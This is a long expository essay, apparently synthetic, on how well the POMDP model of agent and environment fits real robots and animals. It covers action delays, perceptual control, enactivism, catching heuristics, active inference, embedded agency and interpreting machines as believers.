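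A faster network would still leave some delay, because the robot keeps using each chunk after it arrives. According to *VLALagBench* (2026), if the robot executes H commands from each chunk after a computing delay of L steps, the commands are based on observations that are on average (H − 1)/2 + L steps old. With 25 commands per chunk and a delay of 5 steps, the average age is 17 steps, or 340 milliseconds at 50 commands a second. Using fewer commands from each chunk would reduce this age, but the robot would have to compute and switch chunks more often.

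### Whether the ongoing action was missing

A defender of the POMDP can accept all of this. The world state should include everything outside the controller that affects what happens next, including a command that the body is still executing. A modeller who leaves that command out has chosen the wrong states, and the proofs of equivalence show that choosing better states fixes the problem without changing the formalism.

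On the opposing reading, the repair works only because it restores something the standard description left out. In T(s, a, s′), the letter a stands for both the action the agent has just chosen and the action that is moving the world. When the world keeps changing while the agent computes, these are different actions, and the modeller has to notice this before the formalism can help. The losses of Soft Actor-Critic and the uninformed grasping arm show what can happen when the modeller overlooks the difference.

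The mathematics supports the defender's view of what a POMDP can express, but it does not justify a diagram or a learner that omits the ongoing action. The observation function O(s′, a, o) also needs more care, because a has to be the command in force when the sensor took the reading. That may not be the latest command, and the robot may not be able to identify it with certainty. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) notes that the true delay varies with network traffic, processor scheduling and the number of commands waiting. A careful model would therefore treat the delay as hidden too.

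Even the newer methods keep some turn-taking. Real-time chunking assumes that each observation arrives the moment the controller uses up the previous command, and it ignores timing within a step. A robot moving at 1 m/s with 50 steps a second travels 2 cm during each step, which may matter little for folding a shirt but more for detecting a sharp knock.

Turn-taking also cannot fully explain schip666's trouble. Even in a simulator that froze the world during every computation, a starting motor would draw a surge of current, and a controller that ignored its own command would misread it. If the world keeps moving during computation, the controller may also pair the surge with the wrong command. A robot can largely avoid both errors by stopping before every reading, but Xiao and colleagues' real arm took twice as long that way, and an animal that senses continuously as it moves can seldom stop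 for each reading.

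## The view that perceiving is itself a kind of acting

A robot that stops before every reading senses, then computes, then acts. The remedies so far all keep this order and enlarge the world state, store the last command or allow for delays. Some philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists think the order itself is mistaken. In their view, movement is part of how an animal perceives, so the animal does not first receive a reading and then work out how much of it came from its own movement.

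### Dewey's circuit

A child sees a candle, reaches for it, burns a finger and pulls back. Psychologists in the 1890s described this as two reflexes in a row, with the light as the stimulus for reaching and the burn for withdrawing. Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), objected that the episode starts with an act of looking. The child moves its head and eyes, which affects what it sees, and keeps watching the candle to guide its arm. The burn then changes how the child sees the candle, which is now a light that hurts to touch.

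Dewey made the same point about a loud noise, which is a different experience for someone reading, hunting or keeping watch alone at night. Hearing it also involves the posture of the head and the tension of the ear muscles, and a person who runs away does so partly to get rid of the sound. Dewey called this "a circuit, not an arc". "Stimulus" and "response" are roles that events have in the circuit, and one event can have both.

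A POMDP can represent much of this. Its observation function lets movement affect what the agent observes, and agents with different beliefs will draw different conclusions from the same sound. The harder case is a child who has found that bright things are sometimes fun, sometimes food and sometimes painful. For Dewey, this child does not yet have a definite stimulus, and finding one is the same problem as finding out what to do. A modeller could treat the kind of light as a hidden state, but would still have to list the possible observations in advance. Dewey's objection applies more to that fixed list than to the belief update.

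### Controlling a perception

Powers, who thought that von Holst had connected the circuit wrongly, held that an animal's behaviour is its means of controlling its perceptions. A simple version of the control loop has two equations. Here p is the perceived quantity, r the value the animal wants it to have, o the animal's output, d an outside disturbance and g the gain, which sets how strongly the animal responds to an error:

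- o = g(r − p)
- p = o + d

Solving them together gives p = (gr + d) / (1 + g) and o = g(r − d) / (1 + g). With a gain g of 99, a target r of 0 and a disturbance d of 10, the perceived quantity p is 0.1 and the output o is −9.9. The animal has cancelled 99% of the disturbance without measuring it, as Hershberger's thermostat does.

Suppose that each unit of output changes p by k units, so that p = ko + d. With a high gain, o is then close to (r − d) / k, so the slope of the response to d depends almost entirely on k, which describes the animal's surroundings. An experimenter who recorded only d and o would see a regular response to a stimulus and might look for the rule behind it in the animal's brain instead.

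Both equations hold at once, so neither sensing nor acting comes first. But the loop controls the reading, which may be wrong. Suppose the quantity that matters is x = o + d, and the agent's output disturbs the sensor by adding o/2 to the reading, so that the reading is p = 1.5o + d. A loop with a very high gain holds the reading at its target of 0 by setting o to −2d/3, which leaves x at d/3. With a disturbance of 10, the reading is on target but the real quantity is off by about 3.3. An agent that controls its perceptions therefore still has schip666's problem if its actions disturb its sensors.

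### Sensorimotor contingencies

O'Regan and Noë proposed in 2001 that seeing consists in mastering sensorimotor contingencies, their term for the regular ways sensory input changes as one moves. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, gives the example of a sponge, whose softness a person can feel only by squeezing it.

Pak separates two kinds of contingency, constraints and habits. A constraint follows from physics alone, as when the view shifts right because the head turns left, while a habit develops over time. If a ribbon connects a baby's arm to a hanging mobile, Newton's laws determine how far the mobile swings for a given movement, but only the baby's own pattern of playing makes it swing in a particular rhythm.

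In a simple mathematical version, the sensory state is a vector and each action is a matrix that multiplies it. A camera with four pixels in a ring might read (1, 0, 0, 0), and turning one step would change this to (0, 1, 0, 0). The same matrix works for any picture, so an agent could learn what turning does without first identifying what it sees. However, as Pak points out, this theory assumes that only the agent's action changes the sensory state, and real sensors and muscles are not linear. To tell its own footsteps from someone else's, an agent needs to account for both its own actions, which Ay and Zahedi's sensor β leaves out, and changes it did not cause, which this theory leaves out.

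Experiments by Held and Hein support the idea that movement matters for learning to perceive. In Pak's account, kittens learned to recognise the edge of a drop only if their own movements controlled what they saw, not if they were moved passively. The active kittens could have learned a set of contingencies, or a forward model of the kind that Held's "correlation store" would supply, and the experiments do not show which.

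### Perception as a closed loop

In *Perception as a closed-loop convergence process*, Ahissar and Assa (2016) turn the idea into a hypothesis about brains. They contrast it with open-loop perception, in which signals run from the sense organ to some final stage in the brain without affecting the organ on the way.

A rat's whisker shows why Ahissar and Assa think the open-loop account fails. The whisker bends when it touches something, but a curvature of about 0.02 per millimetre can come from an object 60% of the way along the whisker or from one in another direction, 90% of the way along. Telling them apart requires the angle through which the whisker has turned. An efference copy, a record of the motor command, could in principle supply that angle, but Ahissar and Assa argue that such copies are not precise enough. For vision, they estimate that the copy is about a hundred times too coarse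 for the finest eye movements. This is a serious objection to relying on efference copies for fine detail, though sensors in the muscles and skin might provide what the copies lack.

Their own proposal is that an animal perceives an object by including it in a loop that runs from the sense organ through the brain and back to the muscles that move the organ. The loop has three equations:

- s = f(m, u)
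- dn/dt = g(n, s)
- dm/dt = h(m, n)

Here s stands for the sensory variables, m for the motor variables, n for the neuronal variables and u for the state of the environment. As the animal keeps scanning the object, the whole loop approaches a steady pattern, and different objects or features produce different patterns. Unlike Ay and Zahedi's β, the function f takes the movement directly as an argument.

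Ahissar and Assa built a robot to demonstrate this. Its camera reported only changes in brightness, and it faced a screen that was half dark and half grey. The difference between the rates of brightening and darkening events was proportional to the contrast q times the camera's turning speed ω:

r_on − r_off = C · q · ω

The program added up this difference over time and used the total to adjust the turning speed, so the camera settled into a regular side-to-side swing. The swing followed a different cycle for a contrast of 0.9 than for one of 0.5, so an observer could tell the contrast from the swing. The robot also followed a moving edge smoothly, although no one had programmed it to.

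A robot that knew its turning speed could use the same equation to find the contrast more simply, with one division and without waiting for its movement to settle. If C is 100 and the difference is 450 events per second, the contrast is 0.9 when the camera turns at 5 degrees per second and 0.45 when it turns at 10. The demonstration therefore shows that a closed loop can distinguish contrasts, but not that perceiving them requires a closed loop.

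Ahissar and Assa list experiments that could distinguish their hypothesis from two open-loop alternatives. In one, perception depends only on sensory input. In the other, it also depends on movement, but the input does not redirect that movement during a single act of perception.

| Test | Input alone | Input and preset movement | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyse the sense organ but preserve its input | No effect | Worse perception | Worse perception |
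| Move the organ along a path recorded earlier | No effect | No effect | Worse perception |
| Check whether its movement settles into a pattern specific to the object | No | No | Yes |

Some evidence counts against the first alternative. A patient who had never been able to move their eyes moved their head in a pattern similar to eye movements, but more slowly, and people with partly paralysed eye muscles reported strange and confusing perceptions. Ahissar and Assa accept that the second alternative could also explain these cases. They also have to account for the perception of brief flashes, since people's eye movements can show that they have roughly categorised an image only 150 milliseconds after it appears. They reply that a flash starts the process, and that finer detail takes hundreds of milliseconds more.

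A POMDP agent belongs in neither open-loop column. It chooses each movement, including those it makes to gather information, based on what it has sensed. A path recorded earlier would often point its sensor at the wrong place, so it too would do worse in the second test. The proposed experiments can therefore distinguish active from passive perception more easily than they can distinguish an agent that relies on a closed loop from one that maintains a belief.

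### One system instead of two

Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An Enactivist-Inspired Mathematical Model of Cognition*, asked what the mathematics would look like if one assumed this family of views. Enactivism is the view that minds arise from an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Radical enactivists hold that basic minds contain no representations, meaning inner states that could be true or false of the world. Weinstein and colleagues take no side in that debate, but adopt five enactivist principles as axioms.

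The basic object is a transition system, which consists of a set of states X, a set of labels U, and a list T of the possible moves from one state to another under each label. In a sensorimotor system, each label is a pair of a sensation and a motor action. Both the agent and its environment are systems of this kind. Coupling them means pairing every state of the agent with every state of the environment and keeping only the moves that both systems allow under the same label.

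Weinstein and colleagues describe an agent that senses nothing and alternates between trying to move left and trying to move right in a two-by-two grid. If a wall is in the way, it stays where it is. The agent has two internal states and the grid has four cells, so the coupled system has eight states. Wherever it starts, the agent steps back and forth along one row after at most one blocked move. This pattern uses only four of the eight states and belongs to the coupled system, not to the agent or the grid alone.

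They judge an agent's sensor by its sufficiency rather than its accuracy. Let h(x) be the sensation in state x. The sensor is sufficient if, whenever h(x) = h(y) and the same action leads from x to x′ and from y to y′, then h(x′) = h(y′). The present sensation and action then determine the next sensation.

Suppose a scent fills the top-left cell of the grid and the agent's sensor reads 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The sensor is not sufficient, because it reads 0 in both the top-right and bottom-right cells, but moving left reaches the scent only from the top-right cell. A sufficient sensor has to split the label 0. The agent can reach the scent from the top-right cell by moving left, from the bottom-left cell by moving up, and from the bottom-right cell by no single move, so all four cells need their own labels. Weinstein and colleagues prove that the coarsest sufficient refinement of a sensor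 is always unique. In a deterministic world like this one, this refinement gives the same classes as Ay and Löhr's *Umwelt*.

They also tested a procedure for finding such refinements. A simulated mouse ran through a branching maze with 15 states, turning left or right at each junction, and its sensor at first detected only whether cheese was present. The program split a label at random whenever the same label and action led to different results, and merged labels that led to the same results. Over 20 runs, it took an average of 364 steps to find the coarsest sufficient labelling. But the program could redefine the sensor itself to distinguish places it had previously confused. Most robots cannot do this and would have to use memory to tell such places apart.

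The model's brain updates its internal states much as the controller in Ay and Zahedi's loop does, so a controller that keeps beliefs is again a special case if its actions are deterministic. The formalism does not describe its internal states as beliefs, but it allows them to be. Enactivists can therefore use it to state their position, though it does not show that the belief-based account is wrong.

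### How much controller a body needs

Enactivists and roboticists also argue that an agent may need to compute very little because its body does part of the work. A passive walking machine, for example, can walk down a slope with no controller at all. Montúfar and colleagues measured how far this can reduce the size of a controller. They considered reactive agents, which choose actions from the current sensor reading s. The probability that the world moves from state w to w′ is then

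P(w; w′) = Σₛ Σₐ β(w; s) · π(s; a) · α(w, a; w′)

The agent can change only the policy π. If two actions have the same effect, or the sensor cannot distinguish two situations, many policies produce the same P and so the same behaviour. In the experiments of Zahedi and colleagues, for example, the fast wheel's inertia led to the same next reading for three different commands. A controller needs only one policy for each behaviour, and the number of independent ways behaviour can vary, d, may be much smaller than the number of ways policies can.

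For one type of neural network, Montúfar and colleagues prove that |S| + d − 1 hidden units are enough, where |S| is the number of sensor states that occur during the behaviour. They tested this on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joint sensors and 12 actuators, each with 16 possible values. Their general lower bound implies that a network able to carry out every possible policy would need more than 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units. The robot met only 63 common sensor states during one walking gait, and d was 3, so 65 units should be enough. They trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 units. The best networks came close to the target distance of 20.6 metres in 30 seconds at about the predicted size.

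Much of this reduction comes from requiring only one gait. The researchers generated the gait with a program that repeated fixed oscillations and used no sensors, and they excluded the rarer sensor states from their count. The result supports the claim that bodies can make control simpler, but it does not require changing the order of sensing and acting, since the agent still senses and then acts.

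### Catching a fly ball

*Sensor-Based Control for Collaborative Robots* (2020) contrasts two accounts of how a baseball outfielder catches a high ball. In one, the fielder predicts where the ball will land and runs there. In the other, the embodied account, the fielder runs so as to control how the ball appears to move. Catching is then a feedback problem, and the fielder doesn't need to simulate the ball's flight.

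Seville Chapman worked out the geometry for a ball coming straight towards the fielder. Suppose the ball travels horizontally at speed v and lands after time T. Without air resistance, its height at time t is (g/2) · t · (T − t), where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. A fielder standing at the landing point is at a horizontal distance of v(T − t) from the ball. If α is the angle at which the fielder looks up, then

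tan α = (g/2) · t · (T − t) / (v(T − t)) = gt / 2v

For a fielder standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate. If the fielder is too far back, the rise slows down, and if the fielder is too close, it speeds up until the ball passes overhead. The rule is to run forward when the rise slows and back when it speeds up, so that the tangent keeps rising at a constant rate.

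To see why this works for a running fielder, suppose the tangent rises at any constant rate c. The distance to the ball is its height divided by ct, which is (g/2c) · (T − t). This reaches zero at time T, just as the ball lands. Here are the values for a ball that flies 15 metres in 3 seconds:

| Fielder | tan α after 1 s | tan α after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Stands at the landing point | 0.98 | 1.96 |
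| Stands 6 m too far back | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Stands 6 m too close | 2.45 | Ball has passed overhead |
| Starts 6 m too far back and runs in at 2 m/s | 0.70 | 1.40 |

The fielder's own running changes α, but the rule uses the total change without separating out the part the fielder caused. This is the best example of the view in this section, because von Holst's subtraction would add nothing to the rule. The fielder still has to allow for gaze before applying the rule, because α is an angle from the horizontal, while the position of an image on the retina also depends on where the eyes and head are pointing.

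Chapman wrongly thought that the air barely affected the ball. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) reports that later studies nevertheless supported the rule for fielders, for dogs catching Frisbees and for mobile robots. Feedback can correct for a path that is only roughly a parabola. But a ball hit almost straight up has a strong backspin, which can slow its horizontal movement on the way up and speed it up again on the way down. Some of these paths have a sharp point or a loop at the top. McBeath and colleagues calculated that a fielder following the rule would run back and forth under such a ball, as professional players sometimes do.

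Those mistakes suggest that fielders do not predict the flight with accurate physics. They don't rule out prediction, since a fielder who expected every ball to follow a parabola would also make mistakes.

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Belousov, Neumann and colleagues replied to the embodied account by modelling the catcher as a POMDP. The state contains the positions and velocities of the ball and the catcher, and the direction of the catcher's gaze. The actions are a force that moves the body and a change of gaze. Readings of the ball get noisier as the gaze moves away from it, so the body's posture affects the observation through the state. The catcher can also run faster in the direction of its gaze than backwards.

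At each step the simulated catcher updates a Gaussian belief, plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again. The plan minimises a combination of final distance from the ball, uncertainty along the way and effort. No one programmed in the rules for catching, but in a simulation with the ball flight in the table and a catcher starting about 6 metres from the landing point, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rose almost linearly. The catcher's path also fitted three other rules from the literature, including one that keeps the ball's horizontal bearing constant, which the catcher did to within 5 degrees.

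These rules appeared when the catcher was fast enough to keep watching the ball. When the ball was too fast for that, the catcher had to turn away and run, so there was no visual angle to control and the rules no longer applied. Belousov and colleagues also found that the best policy depended on noise and delay. If the ball's flight is hard to predict, long forecasts are little better than guesses, so the catcher does better to react to what it sees. Planning ahead works better when the flight is predictable and the reaction time is a large part of the time available.

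The policies are only approximately optimal, because the planner assumes that future readings will take their most likely values. Still, the simulation shows that a fielder could follow Chapman's rule with or without a belief about where the ball will land. The two accounts differ when the fielder looks away. Running to the right place then requires some memory of the ball, so an account based only on controlling the present view cannot explain the catch.

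### Active inference

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, combines parts of both positions. Its agent has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to hidden causes and to the sensory input they produce. Like Powers's animal, the agent acts to make its input match a target, but the target is a prediction. It can reduce a prediction error either by changing its estimate of the world or by moving so that the prediction comes true.

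Suppose an agent's hand is at 0 cm and the agent predicts that it is at 10 cm. In a simple version of the theory, the agent's estimate μ minimises

F = ½ wₛ(s − μ)² + ½ wₚ(μ − η)²

where s is the sensed position, η the predicted one, and the weights wₛ and wₚ express how much the agent trusts each. The minimum is at μ = (wₛs + wₚη) / (wₛ + wₚ). With wₛ = 9 and wₚ = 1, the estimate is 1 cm, so the agent in effect accepts that its hand has not moved. If it lowers wₛ to 1/9, the estimate becomes 9 cm. Reflexes that pull the hand toward the estimated position now have 9 cm to make up instead of 1. The agent has to turn down the evidence that it is at rest in order to start moving.

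The lower weight must apply only to the estimate, so the theory needs separate settings for sensing and for reflexes. If wₛ also scaled the strength of the reflex, lowering it would weaken the movement, because the pull would fall from 9 × 1 = 9 to 1/9 × 9 = 1. The theory differs from von Holst's subtraction because a lower weight weakens everything that arrives through the sensor, including touches from outside. Laboratory measurements of attenuation can test this difference.

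Critics object that an agent whose only aim was to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there. Defenders answer that an animal expects to eat and move about, so going hungry in the dark would surprise it. This avoids the problem, but the modeller has to supply the expectation, which now serves as a reward function. Weinstein and colleagues see a primitive form of surprise in their own model when the same sensation and action lead to different results. They leave open whether sufficiency captures the same ideas as Friston's theory more generally.

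Using predictions as goals also makes it harder for an agent to know what is happening, because active inference, unlike a standard POMDP, does not keep beliefs and rewards apart. In the example above, the agent estimates that its hand is at 9 cm when the hand is still at 0. If something is holding the hand in place, the error will persist until the agent gives its senses more weight again. A robot that worked this way would be slow to notice a jammed motor while trying to move.

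## The view that the line between agent and world is a choice

Whether a jammed motor is a fault in the agent or an obstacle in its surroundings depends on where the agent ends. schip666 thought of the motor as part of the robot, while Ay's group counted it as part of the world, so they disagreed about whether the diagram lacked an arrow. On the view in this section, neither was wrong, because the modeller chooses the boundary and nothing in the robot fixes it.

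### Which side the motor is on

Sutton and Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line close to the controller. They usually count a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware as part of the environment. Ay and Zahedi's loop has the same boundary, so its agent only receives and sends signals.

Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents and Environments*, draw the line around the whole machine. Their agent consists of a controller and a body, whose sensors turn stimuli into percepts and whose actuators turn commands into actions. A command can therefore differ from the action that follows. A program that shops for a household may command a purchase of 12 rolls of toilet paper and get none, because the store has run out. The body can also act without the controller, as in a human reflex. But they add that the controller treats body and environment together, so they too need a line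 around the controller alone when they describe how it works.

Here is how the parts of the stall example change roles:

| | Line around the controller | Line around controller and body |
|---|---|---|
| Command to start the motor | The agent's action | A message inside the agent |
| Motor speed | World state | State of the agent's body |
| Current reading | Observation | A message inside the agent |
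| Wheels pushing on the floor | World state | The agent's action |
| Jam from a seized gear | World state | A fault in the agent |
| Jam from a brick | World state | World state |

The two drawings that schip666 found describe the same physics but place the line between agent and world differently. With the outer line, the path from the starting motor to the current sensor lies wholly inside the agent, where Zahedi's schematic has its arrow for "Internal stimulation", whereas with the inner line it runs through the world.

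The motor-driver chip with the timer is a similar case. If the chip counts as part of the agent, the agent gates its own sensor after each start. If it counts as part of the world, the agent has a stall sensor that responds late, which the observation function O can describe.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) doubt that real agents have a clean boundary with their environment. In their example, Alexei plays a video game that he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller, so it is obvious which things are observations and which are actions. Emmy acts in the real world. She is inside the environment she is trying to influence and is made of the same kind of parts, so she has no well-defined input and output channels. On this view, the start command is a voltage in a chip that affects the motor as any other voltage would, and only the person describing the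 robot singles it out as an action.

### A model with the boundary built in

A Cartesian world model makes the boundary explicit. It is a POMDP without the reward and discount factor, but with a set of internal states for the agent. (The name refers to Descartes, who separated mind from matter.) Each step has four parts:

1. decide(i) gives the action a for the internal state i.
2. execute(e, a) gives the probability of each new environment state e′.
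3. observe(e′, a) gives the probability of each observation o.
4. orient(o, i) gives the probability of each new internal state i′.

The observation depends on the action, as in the standard POMDP. The memory update does not receive the action, which is harmless here because the `decide` function is deterministic.

Because the definition includes no reward, a modeller can attach a goal to world states, sensor readings, internal states or actions. A robot's goal might be a turning motor, a low current reading, the internal state that normally follows a low reading, or sending a start command. Ay's dreaming agent has a goal about its sensor readings, so false readings satisfy it. But behaviour seldom reveals which kind of goal an agent has. We can describe a thermostat's goal as a warm room, a certain sensor reading or a certain internal state, and if its internal state simply copies its reading,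 no experiment on its behaviour can distinguish the last two.

The model also assumes that the environment affects the agent's internal state only through observations. This assumption can easily fail for a real robot. Suppose the motor and the processor share a battery, and starting the motor lowers the voltage so much that the processor restarts with an empty memory. The internal state has then changed without an observation causing it. A modeller could add "restart" to the list of observations, but that would cover only this case. An agent can also damage itself by accident, and *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* gives the example of one that drops a rock on its own head.

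Another difficulty is that an agent's memory is too small to represent every possible state of a world that includes the agent. A robot with ten bits of memory has 1,024 internal states. A full description of its world includes those ten bits and whether the motor is stalled, which makes 2,048 possibilities, so the robot can't have a separate internal state for being certain of each one. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* puts it, an agent can't fit inside its own head. The robot can still keep track of whether the motor is stalled, which takes far less memory.

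An agent inside its world also has trouble comparing its options. In a POMDP, T(s, a, s′) has a value for every action, even one the agent never takes, because the action comes from outside. If the action is just another fact about the world, the obvious replacement is the conditional probability

Pr(s′ | s, a) = Pr(s′ and a | s) / Pr(a | s)

and this divides by zero for any action the agent is certain not to take. A little uncertainty removes the zero but may leave a misleading answer. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it associates that path with the harm that a damaged agent would do. Trying every action now and then works better, if the agent meets similar situations often enough.

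These difficulties matter most for agents that reason about themselves. schip666 stood outside the robot, as Alexei sits outside the game, and could model the motor without having to fit the model into the robot's memory or predict the builder's own choices. A boundary that occasionally leaks is good enough for that purpose.

### The fixed policy

Drawing a boundary between agent and world usually means assuming that the agent's side stays the same while the world changes. In a POMDP, the state changes from step to step while the policy is a fixed rule. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, depends on this assumption, because if the goals could change freely at every step, some sequence of goals would fit any behaviour. The method can therefore go wrong with children, whose way of making decisions changes as they grow up.

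In robotics, the assumption encourages designers to concentrate on the decision rule and neglect the motors and sensors that connect it to the world. It can also mislead a robot that models itself this way. If a slow processor delays a command, the wheels may do something the rule would not have produced. Because the robot models itself as a faultless function from readings to actions, it can attribute the mismatch only to something in the environment, such as a slope that is not there.

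*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent as a function from its history of actions and observations to the probabilities of its next action. A robot that behaves differently after being started a thousand times has a different history, so one fixed function can describe all its learning. But damage might not appear in the history, and if a failing memory chip changes how the robot responds to the same history, the function itself has changed.

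### Reading beliefs into a machine

If the boundary is a choice, the beliefs of whatever lies inside it may also depend on a choice. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine and ask when an observer could consistently describe it as an agent with beliefs and a goal. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this kind of description the intentional stance. Dennett judged the stance by whether it improves predictions, whereas Biehl and Virgo check the description against the machine's inner workings.

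Their machine has an internal state m. At each step it receives an input i and moves to a new state m′, and its output ω(m) depends only on its current state. The observer supplies a POMDP, with hidden states h and a reward, and a map ψ from internal states to beliefs. Thus ψ(h | m) is the probability of h that the observer attributes to the machine when it is in state m. Let κ(h′, i | h, a) be the probability that action a in hidden state h leads to h′ and produces input i, which combines the POMDP's T and O. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

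- **Consistent beliefs.** Whenever input i takes the machine from m to m′, the belief for m′ is the one Bayes' rule gives: ψ(h′ | m′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / Pr(i | m). The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all h′.
- **Optimal actions.** The output ω(m) is the best action in the POMDP for an agent with the belief ψ(h | m).

The first condition applies only to inputs that have some chance of occurring according to the POMDP.

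Consider a controller with two internal states, Calm and Alert. A low current reading puts it in Calm and a high reading puts it in Alert. In Calm it keeps the motor running, and in Alert it restarts the motor. With the figures from the earlier stall example, and stalls that occur independently from step to step, Bayes' rule gives these chances of a stall:

| Reading | New internal state | If the motor was already running | If the controller had just restarted it |
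|---|---|---|---|
| High | Alert | 49% | 2% |
| Low | Calm | 0.1% | 1% |

The alert state would have to stand for beliefs of both 49% and 2%, so no observer can consistently describe this controller as tracking its motor correctly. A controller with four states, one for each combination of last action and reading, would pass the test for beliefs.

The two-state controller has another interpretation, though. The observer can attribute to it an imaginary world in which the sensor ignores the action and a free motor always gives a high reading with probability 0.108. A high reading then always means a 15% chance of a stall and a low one a 0.1% chance, so each internal state corresponds to a single belief. Let the reward be −10 for failing to restart a stalled motor, −1 for restarting a free one, and 0 otherwise. At 15%, the expected reward is −1.5 for leaving the motor alone and −0.85 for restarting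 it. At 0.1%, it is about −0.01 for leaving the motor alone and about −1 for restarting it. Actions in the imaginary world have no effect on later stalls or readings, so the better immediate choice is also the best in the long run, and the controller always makes that choice.

The machine is thus a rational agent in a world that does not exist. Biehl and Virgo allow for this because their conditions concern only the machine and the interpretation, not the machine's real surroundings. The hidden states and the reward need to exist only as mathematics. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which its internal state influences hidden states.

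Their worked example is a machine whose state m is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If m is 0 and the input is 1, the machine's rule gives the new state 15/20 − 1/2 = 0.25. The rule is defined without reference to probability, but this step is a belief update in a POMDP that Sondik solved in 1978. That POMDP has two hidden states and a sensor that responds differently under each action. After the move, but before the input is taken into account, the two hidden states are equally likely. The first produces input 1 with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the new belief in the first is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The threshold of 0.1188 is the belief at which Sondik's best policy switches actions.

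The definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes any machine that only approximates Bayes' rule, probably including most animals.

### Beliefs that depend on goals

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system by its behaviour alone, without its internal states. An observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs looks for an imaginary environment in which this behaviour gives the best chance of succeeding at least once. The environment includes a success signal that the system never sees.

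The resulting beliefs can look strange. Suppose an agent's goal is at least one success in two steps. With probability 0.9 it succeeds on the first step and moves to environment X. Otherwise it fails and moves to environment Y. It can't tell X from Y. On the second step, action A succeeds only in X and action B only in Y. A leaves the agent's chance of at least one success at 0.9, because in X it has already succeeded, while B raises that chance to 1. The best agent therefore chooses B and acts as though it were certain to be in Y, even though by Bayes' rule it is probably in X.

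McGregor and colleagues prove that if an observer's description fits an agent of this kind now, an updated version will fit it at the next step. The observer updates the description by applying Bayes' rule to the latest action and reading, assuming that the agent has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering. The observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent believes it is in Y or has stopped caring about X. The result can fail for agents with limited memory, whose best policy may be to act at random.

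### A model for every regulator

In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Yet researchers have built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model inside. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that the original proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove a different theorem that covers all regulators, but in which the model depends partly on how an observer interprets the regulator.

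Their systems are deterministic. Let x be the agent's state and y the environment's. The observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R that the pair never leaves once it has entered. When the agent is in state x, the observer says the agent believes that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) is in R. These beliefs specify which environment states are possible but don't assign them probabilities.

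A thermostat illustrates this. The room warms by one degree per step when the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree per step when it is idle. The sensor reports "cool" at 20 °C or below, which makes the thermostat heat, and "warm" at 21 °C or above, which makes it idle. G contains every pair with a temperature from 19 to 22 °C.

| Thermostat's state | Belief with a larger R | Belief with a smaller R |
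|---|---|---|
| Heating | 19 or 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Idle | 21 or 22 °C | 21 °C |

Both choices of R work. With the smaller R, the room alternates between 20 and 21 °C, and the thermostat's belief always contains only the actual temperature. With the larger R, its belief is less precise than it could be. A perfect reasoner who had heated a room at 19 or 20 °C and then heard "cool" would know that the room was now at 20 °C, but the thermostat's belief still includes both 19 and 20 °C. Virgo and colleagues permit this kind of forgetting, as long as the belief never excludes a state that is still possible.

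They prove that an agent keeps the pair within R if and only if the beliefs read off from R update consistently in this sense. So every good regulator has a model of its environment, on some interpretation, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop holding a door open, for example, has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always the whole of R. The interpretation explains much only when beliefs change with the evidence, as they do for a detective who rules out suspects one by one.

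G can include facts about the agent as well as the environment. For example, a robot may have to keep its motor cool. The motor's temperature is part of the environment if we draw the line around the controller, and the robot then has beliefs about it. If we draw the line around the body instead, the temperature is part of the agent's own state, so its beliefs are only about what is outside the body.

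### Is anything an agent by itself?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that whether something is an agent at all depends on a set of prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a standard definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each condition requires such a choice.

| Condition | Why the answer depends on a choice |
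|---|---|
| It has a boundary | A stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings |
| It is the source of its actions | The result depends on which variables a causal model includes |
| It has a goal | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° can count as pursuing 20° |
| It adapts | A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule has to change |

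Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples show that an observer has to make choices before calling something an agent, but not that these choices are arbitrary, as the paper also claims. For example, an observer has good reason to count a stick as part of a person when studying how the person feels the ground with it, and good reason not to when studying the person's grip.

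### Does an interpretation explain anything?

A description that fits almost any system explains very little, and it is easy to construct an imaginary POMDP that fits any deterministic machine, whether a robot or a vending machine. The POMDP has one hidden state for each internal state of the machine. Inputs arrive at random, and the hidden state responds to each one just as the machine does. The reward is 1 when the action is the one the machine would take in the matching state, and 0 otherwise. The machine can then be interpreted as always being certain and correct about the hidden state and acting optimally.

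McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result. For every deterministic behaviour, there is an environment in which it is the only optimal behaviour, for example one in which the smallest departure from it makes success impossible. They concede that interpreting a behaviour this way will rarely be useful, and that their framework cannot yet rank interpretations.

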